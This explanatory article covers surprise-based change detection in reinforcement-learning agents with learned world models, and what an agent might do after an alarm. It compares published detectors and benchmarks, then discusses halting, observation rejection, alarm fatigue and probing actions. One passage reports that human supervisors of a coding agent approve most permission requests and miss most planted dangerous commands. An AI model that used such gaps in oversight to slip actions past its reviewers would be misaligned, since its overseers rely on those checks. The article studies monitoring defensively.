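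A longer record can correct this. After 1,000 steps, a value that really drifted with a volatility of 0.18 would typically be about 13 units from where it started, while the correlated noise would still be scattered within a few units of the same mean. But an alarm may have to act long before then. Because a Kalman filter assumes independent noise, correlation between its errors would correctly show that its model is wrong somewhere, but not that the world had changed.

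Some wrong models produce errors that are uncorrelated over time. If the robot counts an opening as 1 and a failure as 0, its prediction for the broken door is 0.9. Its error is 0.1 when the door opens and −0.9 when it stays shut. These errors average −0.4, but each attempt is independent of the last, so the usual autocorrelation, which subtracts the average first, is zero.

Multiplying neighbouring errors without subtracting their average solves this. The products then average 0.16 (the square of −0.4) at the broken door and zero at a working one. This is the same calculation as multiplying the errors of two readings from the same situation, with successive attempts as the two readings.

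Even these products don't detect a model with the right mean but the wrong amount of noise. If a sensor's noise doubles, its errors remain independent and still average zero, so only their size reveals the problem. The order of the errors doesn't help with the randomly locked warehouse doors either, because the robot's errors are uncorrelated if it tries each door once.

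## How do surprise alarms perform in agents with learned world models?

A short table of probabilities can model one door and one screen, but an agent that plays a video game from images needs a world model, a neural network that predicts its next observations from its history and actions. Such a network already compares its predictions with the observations it receives, so researchers have tried using its surprise to detect changes in the environment.

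### Surprise in the latent state

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. In the version called DreamerV2, the world model compresses the agent's situation into a latent state, a code of 32 variables that can each take 32 values. At every step, the model produces two probability distributions over this code. The prior uses only the agent's history, and the posterior uses the history and the new image. The surprise signal is the difference between them:

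latent-state surprise = KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The signal takes almost no extra computation because Dreamer already calculates it for training. *VIGOR* (2026) explains that one part of DreamerV3's training objective improves the prior's prediction of the posterior, and another pulls the posterior towards the prior, making the codes easier to predict. A safeguard called "free bits" stops the codes from becoming perfectly predictable but uninformative.

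*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) builds an alarm on this signal and relates it to Itti and Baldi's Bayesian surprise. Both measure a change in beliefs. When a coin is tossed, Itti and Baldi's measure tracks beliefs about the coin's bias, while latent-state surprise tracks beliefs about how the coin landed. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, another toss produces almost no Bayesian surprise but still produces 1 bit of latent-state surprise. If the network's parameters are frozen, beliefs about them cannot change, but latent-state surprise can still be high.

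A random event can therefore raise the signal even when the model predicts its probability correctly. If each image determines the code exactly, the KL divergence equals the Shannon surprise of the code under the prior. A screen that shows one of 16 equally likely images at each step would then produce 4 bits every time, as before.

A learned world model may leave some of the noise out of its code. Encoding a random image improves its reconstruction, which training rewards, but also raises the KL divergence, which training penalises. The code's 32 variables can also hold at most 160 bits, so they could not fully record a screen of 200 random black-or-white pixels. Noise that the code omits does not raise latent-state surprise, but neither does a fault that affects only the omitted details.

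### An alarm without a threshold

Designers usually choose an alarm's threshold by trying it out on examples. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that this requires some idea of what will go wrong, so they derive the threshold from the world model itself. Write P(h, x) for the model's distribution over the latent state given the history h and the image x. P(h) uses only the history, P(x) only the image, and P(∅) neither. The alarm stays silent as long as:

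KL[P(h, x) ‖ P(h)] ≤ KL[P(h, x) ‖ P(∅)] − KL[P(h, x) ‖ P(x)]

The left side is the latent-state surprise, which measures how much information the image adds for an agent that remembers its history. The right side is roughly how much the same image would add for an agent with no memory. In a familiar world, memory helps to predict the image, so the left side should be smaller. When the world changes, memory becomes misleading and the left side can become larger. The right side can be negative if the image alone gives a worse idea of the latent state than no information. The alarm then sounds immediately, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

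This is a more promising way to handle noise than a fixed threshold on surprise. If we again assume that each image determines the code exactly, the last term is zero, and the alarm sounds only if the code was less probable with the history than without it. This is the same as requiring Bayes factor surprise above 1, with the model's prediction from an empty history as the starting belief.

Suppose that without any history, the robot's model assigns each of 50 states a probability of 0.02. An image on the random screen has a higher probability given the history, 1/16, so the alarm stays silent. But a harmless failure to advance in the corridor has a probability of only 0.01, so the alarm sounds. At the broken door, the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the door failing to open, so the alarm stays silent. In this simplified case, the bound avoids false alarms from the noisy TV but still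 doesn't distinguish rare events from model errors. A real network may respond quite differently to an empty history, so this example can't be used to predict how the bound would perform in practice.

The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that the model is correct and that the left side of the bound is zero, meaning the image adds nothing to what the history already predicted. A random screen breaks the second assumption at every step, so the guarantee does not apply. Zollicoffer and colleagues also warn that the inequality can fail without any change in the world, because KL divergences do not obey the usual rules for distances.

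### Results in games and simulated robots

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound in MiniGrid, where an agent must find a key and open a door, in four Atari games, and in the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent moves simulated bodies. They trained each agent in the normal environment, then changed the environment and let the agent continue without retraining. The changes included doors that no longer opened, invisible cars, reversed controls and longer limbs.

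They compared the bound with RIQN, an older detector based on quantile networks, which learn to generate samples from a predictive distribution. They also tried PP-Mare, a simpler method that turns the prior and the posterior back into images and compares them pixel by pixel. They tuned RIQN and PP-Mare for the environments but did not tune the bound.

In normal environments, the bound's false-alarm rate was at most 0.01. RIQN averaged 0.275 in the control tasks and 0.308 in the Atari games, and reached 0.52 in MiniGrid. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RIQN, which was designed for a few measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, rather than images. Even a rate of 0.01, if it applies to single, independent steps, could mean up to a 63% chance of a false alarm within 100 steps.

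The next table shows how quickly the bound detected some of the changes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen step after the change has higher surprise than a randomly chosen normal step, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Environment | Change | Average delay (steps) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari *Freeway* | Cars become invisible | At most 0.01 | At least 0.99 |
| MiniGrid | All movements are reversed | At most 0.01 | 0.99 |
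| Pole on a cart | Strong noise in the images | 2.9 | At least 0.99 |
| Atari *Boxing* | One arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Walking body | Weak noise in the images | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| Four-legged body | Joints have slightly more damping | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Four-legged body | Joints have much more damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

The alarm was fastest when the change was obvious in a single image or movement. It was close to useless for the damped joints, where neither RIQN nor PP-Mare did better than guessing. Damping probably changes each step so little that the next image still looks much as predicted, even if the small differences eventually add up to a different gait.

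The AUC figures measure only the left side of the bound, the plain latent-state surprise, so they don't show whether the right side is a good threshold. Judging the threshold requires both the delays and the false-alarm rates, because an alarm that goes off often will have a short delay even if it is random. RIQN reacted to changes in the pole-and-cart task within about six steps, but its false-alarm rate there was as high as 68%. An alarm that went off at random on 68% of steps would react to a change in about 1.5 steps on average.

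Zollicoffer and colleagues also adapted the bound to a transformer world model. In *Freeway*, false alarms stayed at or below 1%, but the delays rose to between 3 and 13 steps. The bound does not work with diffusion world models that generate images directly, because these have no latent state to compare. The researchers used PP-Mare for those models.

### The back of the door

An alarm can also sound in a normal part of the world that the agent has never visited. In MiniGrid, the agent always started to the left of the door and finished at a goal on the right. It had no reason to turn around after going through it, so its world model learned very little about how the door looks from the other side.

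Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task, and counted only interactions with this fake goal as truly new. The agent wandered back, and seeing the open door from behind set off the alarm. The bound's accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-Mare and 0.21 for RIQN. When they trained another agent from both sides of the door, the bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

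The first agent's alarm was false if it was meant to detect change, because the back of the door had not changed. But the alarm correctly signaled model error, since the world model predicted badly there. The model had not yet learned what the back of the door looked like, which more training could fix.

Training on a wider range of places only partly solves the problem, because the designer has to know which places to include. The problem also tends to grow as the agent improves, because a skilled agent follows a few good routes and a world model trained alongside it gets less and less data from everywhere else.

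### Detectors from 2021 to 2026

Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced RIQN in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, an early attempt to give researchers a common set of tests. The tests covered seven simulated control tasks and eight faults. Four faults affected the agent's sensors, for example by adding noise or setting readings to zero, and four changed the dynamics, for example through wind or altered gravity. Averaged over four detection methods, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. RIQN raised false alarms at 7% to 17% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern considered false-alarm rates of around 10% far too high for practical use.

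RIQN's score is the average distance between the observation and samples from its predictive distribution, without subtracting the distance expected if the model is correct. With Gaussian noise, a perfect model's score averages 1.13 times the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling the noise doubles the score even though the model is still perfect. The normal environments in these tests had no added noise, so the tests would not have revealed the problem.

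More recent detectors differ in how they treat randomness. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) explicitly assumes that any noticeable prediction error by DreamerV3 means the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. That assumption is false in a world with a noisy TV. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) instead uses surprise to reduce the influence of noisy observations.

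In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) deliberately treat noise as a reason for an alarm. They first consider flagging a transition when its probability differs from the one in training, but this would accept familiar random events as normal. Their final definition compares the next state with the expected one, so highly random states also set off the alarm. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid places where the agent's actions have little effect, but the alarm cannot distinguish noise, such as a random screen, from a change in the environment, such as a broken door.

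The guarantee in Prashant and colleagues' title is also weaker than it sounds. They set their threshold using prediction errors from normal runs, and state that this fixes the rate at which the detector catches real changes. Normal runs can determine how often normal errors pass a threshold, but not how large the errors from an unknown fault will be.

The most careful comparison is Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a large prediction error may mean either that something is wrong or that the transition was always hard to predict. Their detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict the current state from the next. It subtracts one model's log-likelihood from the other's, which should cancel the difficulty of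 transitions that are hard to predict in both directions. ACTI then compares the difference with its normal value at the same point in an episode and averages the result over 20 steps.

ACTI had the highest average AUC of the 15 detectors in the main comparison, 0.958 across six environments. A simpler version, which drops the backward model and uses only the forward model, reacted about two steps sooner with no significant difference in AUC, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Its score is the Shannon surprise of the next state, adjusted for the normal level at that time. Both the adjustment and the averaging improved detection.

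That adjustment would not be enough for the robot, because it depends on the time since the episode began, and the forward model uses the same noise estimate in every state. If the robot reached the screen at a different time in each run, the normal level for any given moment would combine levels from the screen, the corridor and the door.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually measure detection, which is to compare scores before and after a change within the same run. Scores can drift during a run even if nothing changes. When the researchers marked an imaginary change in normal runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. They therefore paired each faulty run with a normal run that had the same random seed, and compared the two at the same time step. In a small preliminary study with the usual method, giving the detector access to the agent's actions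 seemed to raise the AUC by 0.09. With matched runs and more agents, the gain was 0.01.

### When the normal environment is noisy

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built tests in which noise is part of normal operation. They chose three levels of noise that lowered an agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%, and trained a separate agent at each level. At a random moment, the noise became correlated across time steps but stayed equally strong, so a detector that responded only to its strength would miss the change.

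They tested PEDM, a leading detector that measures the prediction errors of several neural networks. Their own detector, DEXTER, has no world model. It calculates hundreds of statistics, including autocorrelations, from the last ten readings and checks whether they look unusual. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) later reduced these statistics to two: the average of the ten readings and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the others. The table shows the AUC averaged over the three noise levels and two correlation patterns.

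| Task | Noise affects | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Observations | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pole on a cart | The state itself | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Reaching arm | Observations | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Reaching arm | The state itself | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

PEDM often performed close to chance because each error looked normal on its own. The change was in the order of the errors, which PEDM does not measure because it scores each step separately.

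DEEDEE has no autocorrelation feature, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why it works. One likely reason is that correlated noise does not cancel out over ten readings. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring readings, the average of ten varies almost three times as much as with independent noise of the same strength. Aljaafari and colleagues also ask whether DEEDEE can distinguish kinds of noise or mainly detects that noise has appeared. We cannot tell from the AUC figures, and the paper gives no false-alarm rates.

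These tests show that a detector can miss a change in a noisy environment, but not that the noise caused the miss. In the same study, PEDM's AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for severe faults in the pole-and-cart task without the background noise. Those faults were physical, such as an extra force on the cart, while the faults in the noisy tests were changes in the noise itself. Either the background noise or the different type of fault could therefore explain the drop in performance.

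### A quiet test hides the main weakness

Most of these studies have little or no randomness in the normal environment:

| Study | Randomness in normal runs | Added noise counted as a fault? | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | No added noise | Yes | About 10% of steps |
| Nasvytis and colleagues, new tests | Substantial, at three levels | No, only a change in its pattern | Target of 1% of episodes |
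| Zollicoffer and colleagues | No added noise | Yes | At most 1% |
| Prashant and colleagues | Slight wind and turbulence in one of four tasks | Yes, in the agent's actions | Not given |
| Aljaafari and colleagues, noisy tests | Same as Nasvytis and colleagues | No, only a change in its pattern | Not given |
| Mittag and colleagues | Occasional random actions, slight noise in some tasks | Yes | About 5% of steps, set in advance |

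In four of the six studies, noise is almost always a sign that something is wrong, so an alarm that responds to any noise would do well. The bound of Zollicoffer and colleagues detected strong image noise in most bodies within four steps. This was correct because the models had learned to expect clean images. But the agents never faced a screen whose noise they had learned to expect.

The low false-alarm rates therefore do not show that an alarm can tell noise from model error. Even the crude alarm with a 3-bit threshold, which went off at every image on the robot's random screen, had a false-alarm rate of only 1% in the corridor. PP-Mare only compares pixels, yet after tuning, its false-alarm rates in the Atari games and control tasks also averaged no more than 1%. A low rate seems fairly easy to achieve in these environments.

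The example with 50 states gives some reason to hope that the bound works well in noisy environments, but the published tests do not show whether it does.

### A four-way test

A fair test would vary the noise and the correctness of the model separately. Suppose the robot has correctly learned a model of two rooms with the same door, one quiet and one where a screen shows one of 16 random images at each attempt to open the door. In each room, the researchers then compare a working door with a broken one that opens half the time.

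| Room | Door | Average surprise (bits) | Average excess surprise | Should the alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Works | 0.47 | 0 | No |
| Quiet | Broken | 1.74 | 1.27 | Yes |
| Noisy | Works | 4.47 | 0 | No |
| Noisy | Broken | 5.74 | 1.27 | Yes |

The screen adds 4 bits to the average surprise, while the fault adds only 1.27. In the quiet room, a threshold of 1 bit separates a working door from a faulty one, and most published tests would stop there. In the noisy room, the same threshold triggers an alarm whether or not the door works. Average excess surprise gives the right answer in all four cases.

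Testing one fault is not enough, however, because average excess surprise would still miss a frozen screen. The test should also include faults that leave the total surprise unchanged and changes in the order of events like those of Nasvytis and colleagues.

The agent has to experience the noise during training, or the noisy room will test a model that hasn't learned the noise instead of a correct one. It also needs enough practice in both rooms to avoid repeating the problem with the back of the door. A learned model is never exactly right, but a simulator can supply the true probabilities, so researchers can measure the KL divergence from the truth to the model in each room before they introduce a fault. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark of random environments for world models, distinguishes randomness that is always present from rules that change over time. A good world model should learn constant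 randomness as a spread of possible outcomes, while a rule change makes its learned parameters out of date.

The noise should depend on where the agent is, not only on the time, because otherwise adjusting for time could hide the problem. Each faulty run needs a matching normal run with the same random seed, as Mittag and colleagues did. They also chose the severity of their faults without looking at any detector's results, and repeated everything with ten independently trained agents per environment.

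Researchers should set the threshold using separate normal runs and keep it the same in both rooms, because tuning it for each room would build the expected noise level into the alarm. For each room, they should report the share of normal runs with at least one false alarm, along with missed failures and detection delays. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 1% takes about 300 normal runs without a false alarm. That result would be much stronger evidence in the noisy room than in the quiet one.

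## What should an agent do after an alarm it cannot interpret?

When a robot sees a door stay shut, the cause may be bad luck, a faulty camera or a broken mechanism. Each calls for a different response, and surprise alone does not show which is right. One research group has proposed opposite responses to the same signal, the latent-state surprise of a Dreamer world model.

Zollicoffer and colleagues treat high surprise as evidence against the model. They suggest halting an agent that works near people or handles money, because its next action may do harm. An operator can then work out how to retrain it. In other settings, the agent might adapt its policy while it keeps running. They designed their threshold-free bound to detect permanent changes in the world, not isolated sensor errors.

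*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer et al., December 2025) treats high surprise as a sign of a bad observation, so the agent ignores the surprising data and trusts the model's prediction.

### Rejecting the observation

An agent with several sensors chooses which ones to trust at every step:

1. It gives the world model each sensor's data separately and measures the surprise.
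2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. It switches them off one at a time in that order, measuring the surprise of the remaining data each time.
4. It acts on whichever of these inputs had the lowest surprise.

Missing data would normally raise the model's surprise too, so the researchers trained it with random sensors hidden. They then tested the agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, where up to five sensors failed at once through static, glare, flicker or delay, and at least one always stayed clean. As more sensors failed, an ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that chose its sensors lost much less.

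An agent with a single camera can only accept or reject each image. The world model compresses the image and reconstructs it without using the agent's history. If the reconstruction error is five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent rejects the image and acts on its predicted state instead. When it next accepts an image, it realigns its internal state with that image. On a simulated four-lane road, this method scored highest under all five kinds of image corruption.

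The researchers also tried rejecting images by latent-state surprise, and by a separate network trained to recognise static. With 75% of images corrupted, the agent using the trained network averaged 572 points under static but had negative scores under three of the other four corruptions. The agent using surprise averaged 242 under static, but its average was positive under all five corruptions. This suggests that surprise is most useful for faults the designer did not anticipate.

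A similar rejection rule helped Cosmos, a model that generates video. When researchers corrupted 75% of a clip of a robot arm pouring liquid, the rule raised the generated video's average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The score measures how good the video looks, so it doesn't show whether a robot could safely act on it.

These tests favor an agent that trusts its model, because the roads still worked as the model had learned and clean images kept arriving. If each image is corrupted independently with a probability of 75%, runs of bad images last only four images on average, so the model rarely has to predict far ahead.

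The same rule can hide evidence that the world has changed. Suppose four of a car's five sensors detect a new barrier across the road, and the fifth detects nothing. The model predicts a clear road, so choosing the sensor with the lowest surprise would favour the one that missed the barrier. The single-camera rule could also wrongly reject images of an obstacle because it looks unfamiliar. It would accept an image of the robot's shut door, however, since shut doors look normal.

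An unfamiliar image is not always a reason to distrust the model either. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier on brightened photographs in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. At twice the normal brightness, the classifier was right about 80% of the time. A monitor that rejected all these images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also miss the 6% of ordinary photographs that the classifier got wrong.

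Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a changed world only briefly, in an appendix they describe as outside their main scope. In the game *Crafter*, they made some cows attack like zombies, added a harmless-looking enemy and turned the grass yellow. The agent appeared to score higher when it ignored the most surprising views of the game. But they did not test whether it could still learn that cows had become dangerous.

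A designer can reduce this risk by storing the rejected observations. If the robot rejects images everywhere, the camera is the more likely cause, but if it rejects them only at one door, something there may have changed.

### Rare failures make most alarms false

Halting has its own problem, which is that most of the stops may be unnecessary. Suppose the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. The alarm detects 95% of those failures and also sounds in 5% of normal episodes. The table shows what to expect in 100,000 episodes:

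| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 100 | 95 |
| Model is right | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real. Detecting every failure would barely change that share, because nearly all the alarms come from normal episodes. Reducing the false-alarm rate would raise it much more. If 1% of normal episodes triggered an alarm, about 9% of alarms would be real, and if 0.1% did, about half would be.

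Even a 2% chance of failure can justify stopping. There are about 53 false alarms for every real one, so halting at every alarm is worthwhile if stopping for a real one prevents more than 53 times the harm that a needless stop causes. That might be true for a car approaching a crossing but not for a robot carrying boxes.

A second test can make an alarm much more informative. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the alarm's, a failure is about 27% likely when both are positive. A positive result from a third such test raises this to 87%. Running the same alarm again on the same random screen is not an independent test, because whatever could have caused a false alarm the first time is still there.

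### People stop responding to frequent false alarms

An agent that asks for help depends on someone answering. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied this with students running a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged faulty products while the students worked on another task. In the first experiment, they had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When only 10% of alarms were true, students ended up responding to about 16% of all alarms. When at least 70% were true, they responded to almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

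Ignoring these alarms may have been reasonable. The experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally, so if most alarms were false, a student who could not check them would be right most often by ignoring them all.

In the second experiment, a new group of students could check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. No one ignored nearly all the alarms. But checking reduced how much students got done in their other task. When half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues found much the same pattern when a check took 14 seconds, but a heavier workload affected how students responded.

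Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video to study 36 nurses in a children's hospital. On the general ward, only 1% of alarms about a patient's condition required action, which is close to the 2% in the example above. The study estimated how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when they were outside the room:

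| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care (minutes) | General ward (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The slower responses fit the idea that needless alarms wear people down, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

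Air traffic controllers did not show this effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that aircraft might come too close together, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the warning sounded. This may be because they were already watching the aircraft and could judge each warning for themselves, like the students who could check their alarms. About half the hospital alarms were also correct, but few of them required any action.

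People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of interruptions. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, most of which are probably safe. Hyrax describes a test in which Anthropic included dangerous commands among the requests. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They missed most of them even at the start, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic used the results to support a change that replaces many of these requests with automatic checks.

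Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that an agent should give its operator a quick way to check each alarm. At the door, for example, the robot could send the image, the model's prediction and the results of any further attempts.

### Actions that separate the explanations

Often the agent can gather that evidence itself. Suppose the robot expects the door to open, but the camera shows it shut. The explanation may be chance, a camera stuck on an old image, a broken door or a weak arm that cannot push doors open. Different actions distinguish between them:

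| Next action | Chance | Stuck camera | Broken door | Weak arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel whether the door is shut | It is shut | It is usually open | It is shut | It is shut |
| Try the same door again | It usually opens | It looks shut again | It opens half the time | It usually stays shut |
| Try another door | It usually opens | It looks shut too | It usually opens | It usually stays shut |

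No single action distinguishes all four possibilities. A touch sensor can show whether the door is really shut, but not whether it is broken. Trying the door again helps tell a broken door from bad luck, because repeated outcomes show how randomly the door behaves. Trying another door shows whether the problem lies with this door or with the robot.

A second sensor is useful only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Fog, for example, can obscure the view of two cameras at once. Zollicoffer and colleagues chose not to rely on duplicate sensors because the same unexpected noise might affect them all. A touch sensor is a better check on a camera than a second camera, because darkness and glare do not affect touch.

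Repeating the step works best where the model predicts that failures are rare. After a harmless failure in the corridor, the next step succeeds 99% of the time, so one more attempt is usually enough to show that the failure was chance. Two failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 10,000 pairs of attempts.

A fault in the door takes longer to confirm. Suppose that after an alarm there is a 2% chance that the door is broken, meaning that it opens only half the time. Each further failure then multiplies the odds of a fault by 5, and each opening multiplies them by 0.56. If the door is broken, each attempt adds an average of 0.74 bits of evidence for the fault, which is the KL divergence between the outcomes of a broken door and a working one. The robot would typically need about 14 more attempts to become 95% sure.

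Some agents already wait for repeated failures before they resume learning. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes its world with explicit rules about what each action does. It stops learning after training and resumes if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions keep failing on consecutive visits to the same state. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses the same test but lets the designer choose how many failures restart learning.

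This works well when each rule correctly predicts a single outcome. But on the random screen, a rule that predicted one particular image would fail twice in a row 88% of the time. The agent would keep restarting its learning even though nothing had changed. It needs to compare the number of failures with the number its model predicts.

An agent that stops testing too early can mistake a real fault for noise. Wang and colleagues describe a sampling strategy that takes more readings near a surprising one. If the readings stay surprising up to a set limit, the agent keeps them. If an unsurprising reading comes first, it discards the surprising ones as anomalies. Suppose the robot treats each failed attempt to open a door as a surprise and tries up to three more times. A broken door that opens half the time would open at least once in 87.5% of such tests, and the robot would then discard the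 evidence of the fault.

### Changing where to sample, or splitting the data

Wang and colleagues also designed a policy for responding to mutual information surprise. It requires at least two new observations, because one is not enough to tell whether it is informative or a mistake. When the alarm sounds, the policy selects one of two responses based on what changed in the data.

Sampling adjustment deals with changes in the inputs, such as the places a robot visits. The policy makes the robot explore more widely if it keeps returning to the same few places, and explore less if its visits are too spread out for it to check what it finds.

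Process forking deals with changes in how unpredictable the outputs are for a given input:

1. The agent splits its data into old and new observations.
2. It continues sampling with each set separately, as if each described a different process.
3. It discards the first set to trigger another alarm of the same kind and continues with the other.
4. If both trigger one at once, it keeps the set with more observations.

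The agent can therefore delay deciding whether the old data still apply. When both the inputs and the unpredictability of the outputs have changed, the policy chooses at random between adjusting the sampling and forking, with probabilities proportional to the two changes. If the entropy of the inputs changed by 0.3 and the conditional entropy of the outputs by 0.1, it would adjust the sampling with probability 75% and fork with probability 25%. It does nothing if the main change is a wider range of outputs, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of useful discovery.

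The policy was tested on the simulated pollution map, a grid of 50 by 50 cells where a new source appeared every 50 time steps. Each of the ten mobile sensors took one reading per step, and the agent kept at most 200 readings. During a fork, it combined the maps from the old and new readings, weighting each map in proportion to the square root of its number of readings. With 180 old readings and 20 new ones, for example, the new map would have a weight of 25%.

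The table shows the average squared error of the estimated map with four existing sampling strategies:

| How the agent chose where to sample | Without the policy, 10 readings per step | Without the policy, 25 readings per step | With the policy, 10 readings per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling again near high Shannon surprise | 6.64 | 6.23 | 1.60 |
| Sampling again near high Bayesian surprise | 2.79 | 2.72 | 0.87 |
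| Balancing uncertain and representative places | 2.02 | 1.89 | 1.53 |
| Balancing distant places and model disagreement | 2.07 | 2.00 | 1.49 |

The policy reduced the error by between 24% and 76%. It also did better than the original strategies did with 25 readings per step and room to store 500, so how the agent used its data mattered more than how much it collected. Wang and colleagues always used both responses together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

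In another simulation, the pollution sources disappeared after 250 steps and the remaining pollution decayed more slowly. The policy had intervened often while the map was changing, but it stopped once the map settled. That is what a good alarm should do, though one example with 50 quiet steps is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

Forking can show which data fit the present, but not why the older data stopped fitting. If a sensor became noisier, the old set might trigger the next alarm and the agent would discard it, even though the pollution still behaved the same way and the data were still useful.

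### When another attempt is unsafe or impossible

A pollution sensor can safely take another reading, but another attempt at full speed could be fatal for a car that may have lost its brakes. Small risks also add up. If each attempt at a door had a 1% chance of damaging the robot, the 14 attempts in the earlier example would have a 13% chance of damaging it at least once.

An agent cannot repeat an attempt if the first one permanently changes the situation. A robot cannot drop a glass again after it has shattered, and a second dose of a drug does not repeat the first test, because the patient's condition has changed. Even when a repeat is possible, the agent may have to act before it has time for one.

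The agent can sometimes test its model with a gentler version of the doubtful action. A car can brake lightly on an empty stretch of road, and a robot can push a door with less force. These tests may miss faults that appear only at high speed or under a heavy load, so passing one does not restore full confidence in the model. Looking from another angle or using a different sensor is often safer, since the agent does not have to repeat the action.

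If no safe test is available, the agent needs a fallback that does not depend on the part of the model in doubt. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone cannot switch off its motors in flight, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over while relying on its model's predictions. This is reasonable for a few seconds if the camera has failed and the model is still right, but the car may steer into a real obstacle if it is ignoring camera images that show one.
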